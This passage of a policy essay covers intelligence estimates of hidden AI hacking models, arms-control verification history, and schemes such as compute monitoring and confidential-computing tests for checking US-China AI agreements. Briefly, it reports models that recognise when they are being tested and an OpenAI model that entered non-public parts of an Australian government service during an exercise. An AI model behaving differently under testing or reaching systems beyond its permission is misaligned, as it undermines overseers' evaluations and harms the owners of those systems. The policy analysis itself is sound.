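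The analysts' initial hypothesis was reasonable because Iraq had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors. In November 1990 American intelligence had also thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War it discovered that Iraq had been much closer. The commission found that over the following decade the hypothesis hardened into a presumption. Analysts began to require proof that Iraq did not have the weapons, and some interpreted contrary evidence as a sign of successful concealment.

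The clearest example was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies believed were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story. Iraq would have said the same thing whether it was lying or telling the truth, so the statement had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not have changed the estimate. The matching dimensions should have led analysts to consider enrichment less likely.

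Shared sources made the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction look stronger than it was. Nearly all the information about mobile biological-weapons laboratories came from one man, a fabricator code-named Curveball. The president's daily briefings had a similar effect, because repeated articles on a subject seemed to confirm one another even when they relied on the same source.

According to the Arms Control Association, international inspectors reported before the invasion that they had found no evidence of stockpiles or a revived nuclear programme. Inspectors are more likely than satellites to find a large stockpile, so their failure to find one deserved considerable weight. The commission accepts that even excellent intelligence might have left doubts, because only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop. It mainly blames the agencies for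 not telling policymakers how little evidence they had.

### Should analysts assume that a rival's best work is hidden?

The Washington Times (2025) quotes Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, as saying of Chinese AI, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain." He said Americans should always assume this, and pointed to the sudden progress of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

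History gives him some support, since the United States underestimated the Soviet atomic programme and, in 1990, the Iraqi one. Underestimating can also do more harm than overestimating. A government that prepares for a hacking model that doesn't exist wastes some money, but if it fails to prepare for a real one, it may lose secrets it can never recover. The assumption is also nearly always true in a limited sense, because of developers' internal lead.

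But the assumption doesn't indicate how much better the hidden work is, since it holds whether the hidden model is two weeks or two years ahead of the public one. No evidence can refute it either. If China releases a weak model, an analyst who holds the assumption concludes that the strong one is hidden, and if China releases a strong model, that a stronger one exists. The analyst is giving every observation a likelihood ratio of at least 1, which is the mistake made over Iraq.

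Something similar happened in 1976, when a panel of outside experts known as Team B reviewed the CIA's estimates of Soviet forces. The Senate Intelligence Committee later judged such a review legitimate and some of the panel's criticisms valid. But Team B also suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed a new system for detecting submarines without sound, even though it had found no evidence of deployment. Outside critics are useful for challenging a consensus, but they need to apply the same rules to their own claims.

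The assumption can also feed an arms race. If each government assumes the other has a hidden lead and builds more to match it, both will move faster than their real positions require. Kuiken dismisses this worry because, he says, a race is already under way, but a race can still speed up. Underestimates can also have this effect. According to the National Security Archive, the surprise of the 1949 Soviet test helped prompt an American policy paper that called for massive military spending.

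Governments can avoid much of this problem by separating the estimate from the decision. Suppose a hidden model would cause 100 points of damage to an unprepared country, and faster patching would prevent half of it. If there is a 12% chance that the model exists, patching would prevent six points of damage on average. If patching costs the equivalent of five points, the government should do it even though the model probably does not exist, and nobody has to exaggerate the probability to justify the expense. Patching also threatens no one, so it is much less likely to provoke a rival than building a larger offensive programme.

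Kuiken's advice is therefore reasonable for defence but poor for estimation. If the evidence supports a probability of 12%, an analyst should report 12% and let policymakers decide how much to guard against the risk.

### What a useful estimate looks like

"China probably has a Mythos" is nearly useless as an estimate because nobody could agree later on whether it was right. A better version would be: "There is a 15% chance that on 1 December 2026 a Chinese state agency had a model that could complete the Zero Energy cyber range in at least three of ten attempts. We have low confidence in this figure." The 15% is illustrative. Zero Energy is the British range that neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro completed.

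The estimate has to specify the task and the date, as does any claim of comparable capability. A numerical probability prevents a reader from taking "a real possibility" to mean 10% when the writer meant 40%.

Confidence is separate from probability. An analyst who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a 50% chance with high confidence. An analyst who knows only that the coin may be bent, but not which way, also gives heads a 50% chance, but a few tosses could change that estimate a lot. Similarly, an estimate of 15% deserves low confidence if it relies mainly on the release dates of commercial models, because one good source inside a laboratory could double it or bring it close to zero. Analysts should state how confident they are in the estimate, how many independent sources support it, and which observations would raise or lower it.

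Analysts can then check their record. Of 100 claims they rated at 15%, about 15 should turn out to be true. The truth about secret programmes may take decades to emerge, so analysts also need forecasts they can check sooner, such as whether a published Chinese model will complete Zero Energy by the end of March 2027. A bad record on such forecasts would be a reason to distrust the analysts' estimates of hidden models, though a good record wouldn't guarantee that those estimates are accurate.

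## Could states verify each other's AI cyber capabilities by agreement?

An agreement could let the United States and China check what each other's largest data centres are doing, once somebody has built and tested the equipment needed. But neither side could check that the other has no model above a stated level of hacking skill, because a state can demonstrate a capability but not the absence of a better one. Weapons agreements faced a similar problem, and they worked best for things that were large and hard to copy.

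### What made weapons verifiable

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side cared more about the other's missiles and warheads. Satellites could not count those, but they could count silos, which are large, slow to build and fixed in place. Each country checked the other with *national technical means*, its own satellites, sensors and interception systems. SALT I and later treaties up to New START banned interference with these systems, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

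The freeze didn't stop either country from putting more warheads on each missile, and both did. SALT II, which they signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, dealt with this through a counting rule that didn't require anyone to look inside a missile. If a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher for that type counted as carrying them.

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. But the Soviet Union could keep the longer-range SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory at Votkinsk and checked what left through its gate, eventually with an X-ray machine. Soviet inspectors did similar work at a plant in Utah. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty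 provided. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, which helped the Soviet Union run a large secret weapons programme in breach of it. Negotiators spent six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and company secrets at risk. Six weeks later the New York Times revealed several secret American biodefence projects. In one, a team built a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. The factory made only harmless bacteria, but a visiting inspector would have had trouble working out its purpose from the equipment.

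South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It admitted having built them only in 1993, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had to check that it had kept none. They compared the production records of its enrichment plant with the highly enriched uranium that remained. The records left some uncertainty, but the inspectors found no sign that a bomb's worth was missing. They could do this because uranium can be weighed and because the government wanted them to succeed.

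| Case | What outsiders could check | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| SALT | Silos and submarines, by satellite | Large data centres |
| INF Treaty | Missiles leaving a factory, by inspectors at the gate | Chips leaving a factory or entering a data centre |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Almost nothing | A model that can find flaws to repair or to attack |
| South Africa | Uranium, by weight and plant records | None, because a deleted model may have copies |

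### Why states refuse inspections

Rivals seldom make arms control agreements, even though both would save money by arming less. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attributed this to a problem with inspections. Inspections have to reveal enough to detect cheating, but they may also reveal information that would help the other side in a war, such as where to aim or which defences are weak. If no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough, the rivals keep arming. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this trade-off in the rivalries before the Second World War, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991.

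The two requirements can conflict, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose a state would gain 30 points by cheating and lose 50 if inspectors caught it. Inspections then deter cheating only if they have more than a 60% chance of catching it. Suppose also that the agreement saves each side 20 points of military spending. Both sides should sign if inspectors can exceed that 60% chance by counting silos, and this exposes secrets worth five points. But if inspectors can do so only by examining each side's hacking tools, and this exposes secrets worth 40 points, neither side should sign, because the exposure outweighs the savings.

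Iraq had good reason to worry about what United Nations inspections would expose. American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used them to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. Rivals can sometimes limit what inspections reveal, as they did under the INF Treaty. Inspectors at Votkinsk needed to know only which kind of missile was in a canister, and the two governments argued at length over how much the X-ray machine could show.

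### Why hacking skill is harder to inspect

As with missile silos, a country can declare its large data centres and let inspectors visit them, and satellites can usually find any that use more than about 10 megawatts. But the hacking skill is in the model, and a trillion-parameter model fits on a hard drive. A government could delete its model in front of inspectors and keep a hidden copy. Inspectors in South Africa could compare the uranium they found with what the plant had produced, but no record shows how many copies of a file exist.

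The same model also serves defence. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that agreements are hardest to reach when inspectors cannot tell military from civilian uses and the technology is common in both the armed forces and the economy. AI models that find software flaws meet both conditions. A bank that scans its own code and an agency that scans a foreign ministry's software may send a model nearly the same request. Banning such models would leave hospitals and software makers with fewer ways to find flaws in their own software.

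Inspection would also be unusually risky for the inspected state. An inspector who saw the software flaws a model had found could get them fixed or pass them to the inspector's own intelligence service. Records of how an agency used the model would reveal its targets.

Tests of a declared model avoid some of this exposure, but like tests of released models, they establish only the minimum a model can do. Scher writes that it is not currently feasible to establish the maximum, and that some models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Agreements that require a state to show a capability are therefore much easier to verify than agreements that require it to stay below a certain level of capability.

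### Six ways to check large-scale computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan for checking AI agreements. It covers only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. States would declare their large chip clusters and what they used them for. Verifiers would then have to establish that the declarations were accurate, that the declared work obeyed the rules, that the declared clusters did no undeclared work, and that no large clusters were hidden.

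Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own. The last column of the table shows how each layer would apply to a hacking model that runs on a few dozen chips.

| Layer | How it works | Use against a small hacking project |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips record traces of what they run | Possible, but only on chips that have the features |
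| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Possible, but only on chips with taps |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use and similar signals, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Poor, because small jobs are lost in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Uncertain, because few people need to know |
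| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another | Already in use without an agreement |

According to Baker and colleagues, only the chip features and the network taps might verify rules on small uses of a leading model. They could show that the model's parameters stayed encrypted on approved chips and that verifiers knew of every use. But a state that wanted to cheat would run a copy on a few other chips, which would be very hard to find.

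A rational state that wanted to cheat would choose the method least likely to be detected. Suppose verifiers had a 95% chance of catching false declarations, rule-breaking in declared work and misuse of declared clusters, but a 5% chance of finding a small hidden cluster. The state would use a hidden cluster, and the whole system would have about a 5% chance of catching it, even with better meters in the declared data centres.

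#### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Confidential Computing, one of the chip features, could be useful for hacking tests. The state being tested supplies its model in encrypted form, and the verifier supplies its test in encrypted form. Beforehand, both sides examine the program that will run the model on the test. The chip decrypts the model and the test only for that program, runs it, and signs a short result such as "pass" or "fail". The verifier never sees the model's parameters, and the state can't prepare for the questions.

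The British AI Security Institute has tried some of this technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. This matters more here because the states using the system would be among the world's best hackers and might own models that are good at finding flaws in such products. Each state would also worry that the chip's maker had built in a hidden weakness for the other to exploit.

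Baker and colleagues are optimistic overall. They outline a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, and think states could eventually be confident about each other's large-scale AI development. But they expect that states could evade the verification layers that rely on equipment until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner.

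### Checking a ban on research

Scher's paper, published in June 2026, lists 28 mechanisms governments could use to verify a ban on research that improves leading AI models. The ban would be part of an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. A small secret hacking project would be hard to find for the same reasons as a small secret research project, though the paper is not about hacking.

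The paper cites a study of the improved methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those methods needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small, and considers secret data centres the hardest challenge. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against hidden projects.

Several of the 28 mechanisms would bear on hacking:

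- Rewards could encourage staff to talk. An American programme for reporting financial crime pays informants 10–30% of the penalties and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests asylum for informants and their families.
- Automated filters could read requests to models on monitored chips and flag attempts to build exploits. Telling an attack from a security test would still be difficult.
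- Reviewers could check training data for large collections of exploits. They would need methods for proving which data went into a model, and those are not ready.
- Outside testers could look for unexplained improvements between versions of a declared model. A sudden rise in hacking scores would justify further questions, though it would not prove a violation.

Other mechanisms would do little about hacking. Monitoring chip factories and chip-design software, for example, could slow the growth of computing power, but a state already has far more chips than a hacking model needs. Reviewing large training runs for new methods would miss a small adaptation of an existing model.

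Scher also suggests international search warrants, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member of that treaty can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one. A rule can deter cheating even if nobody invokes it, but governments may also be reluctant to make so serious an accusation, or to invite one in return. Demanding an inspection of an intelligence agency's servers would be even harder.

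The closest precedent for controlling hacking tools by agreement is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. In 2013 it added "intrusion software" to its list of controlled items. Each member applies the list through its own laws, without international inspections. China is not a member.

### Objections and replies

Most criticism has focused on *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an American-Chinese agreement to slow AI development. The plan would require states to declare and monitor about 99% of the world's AI computing power.

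Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that verification cannot produce a deal if no terms are acceptable to both sides. He thinks Washington would not accept a deal that let China catch up, and Beijing would see one that preserved the American lead as containment. He also argues that monitoring equipment would not remove the need for trust, because each side would still have to trust the other's initial declarations, the equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes, and believe that the inspectors were not there to spy.

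Confidential Computing partly addresses the worry about spying, because inspectors who receive only "pass" or "fail" learn few secrets, but it does not address the other concerns. Friedman is right that good monitoring makes a deal possible only if both sides already want one, and Baker and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They say an agreement may need verification, and leave the agreement's terms and enforcement to others.

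The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan it discusses has no procedure for deciding what to ban, beyond the two presidents bargaining and threatening each other. One of the plan's authors replied that even an unstructured arrangement would improve on the present situation, because everyone would at least see what the others were doing. The reviewer answered that governments would hesitate to sign without knowing how they would settle disputes. That hesitation seems especially likely with hacking, because the two sides would have to agree on which security research counted as preparation for an attack.

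The reviewer also fears surveillance, since monitors could read most of what people ask AI models. The author responded that the plan could work even if much more use were private, and that the alternatives would be worse for privacy. An agreement on hacking would conflict more sharply with privacy, because monitors could not recognise exploit development without reading the content, which would include companies' reports of their own unrepaired flaws.

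The reviewer also objects that radar can warn of a missile launch, but a dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to experts who disagree about what it means. A hidden hacking model gives even less warning, because its victims may not learn of an intrusion for years.

### Shared tests, notices and rules of conduct

Friedman prefers to begin with narrow steps, such as notifications, common tests of specific dangerous capabilities, and hotlines. These require states to reveal much less information than inspections do, so the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe is less severe.

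American and Chinese testers could each run a model that both already have, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the same cyber range and compare results. This would show whether they measure hacking skill in the same way, without exposing either side's secrets. Tests of unreleased models would be more useful but much less reliable, because a government could submit a weakened version. Even so, a shared scale would give officials a common meaning for "comparable to Mythos".

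States could also promise to tell each other when a model passed an agreed threshold. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Each can check that the other complies because its own sensors would detect an unannounced launch, but nobody could detect an unannounced model that way. Notice could still help if it gave both countries time to fix their software, and a government later found to have stayed silent would lose some credibility.

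Rules about conduct are easier to check than limits on capability. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. There were no inspections, but victims and security firms could see whether the break-ins continued. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by China-based groups had dropped sharply, although the decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating the agreement.

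An agreement of this kind does not depend on knowing what tools the other side has. If two governments agreed not to attack hospitals, for example, investigators would need to work out who had broken into a hospital, but not whether a person or a model had found the flaw. Attribution would remain difficult, and the rule would at most limit some of the damage, without showing who had a hidden capability.

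### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards earlier in 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that officials had held a first AI dialogue by 24 September.

*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists two commitments on AI from Xi's state visit to the United States that week. The governments would continue their dialogue, with another exchange in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House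 describing the dialogue and channel in nearly the same words. Neither text mentions hacking models, shared tests or inspections.

A channel for reporting incidents could keep a state from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service during an internal exercise. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might think it was an attack. Washington could use the channel to explain quickly what had happened, but a government caught spying would have reason to give the same explanation. Logs or technical details that Beijing could check would make the explanation more believable.

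The public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents countries should report, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced models before release, but the Chinese summary had not listed that subject.

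Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes no joint commitment on military AI and reports only that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

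Bessent's version may hardly restrict hacking, even if both governments keep to it. Espionage is not normally a "major military action", so an AI that quietly copied a ministry's files might fall outside the agreement. Being "involved" could also require very little. In the Chinese campaign that Anthropic caught in 2025, a human operator chose each target and approved a few key steps while Claude carried out most of the operation, and that would probably have met the requirement.
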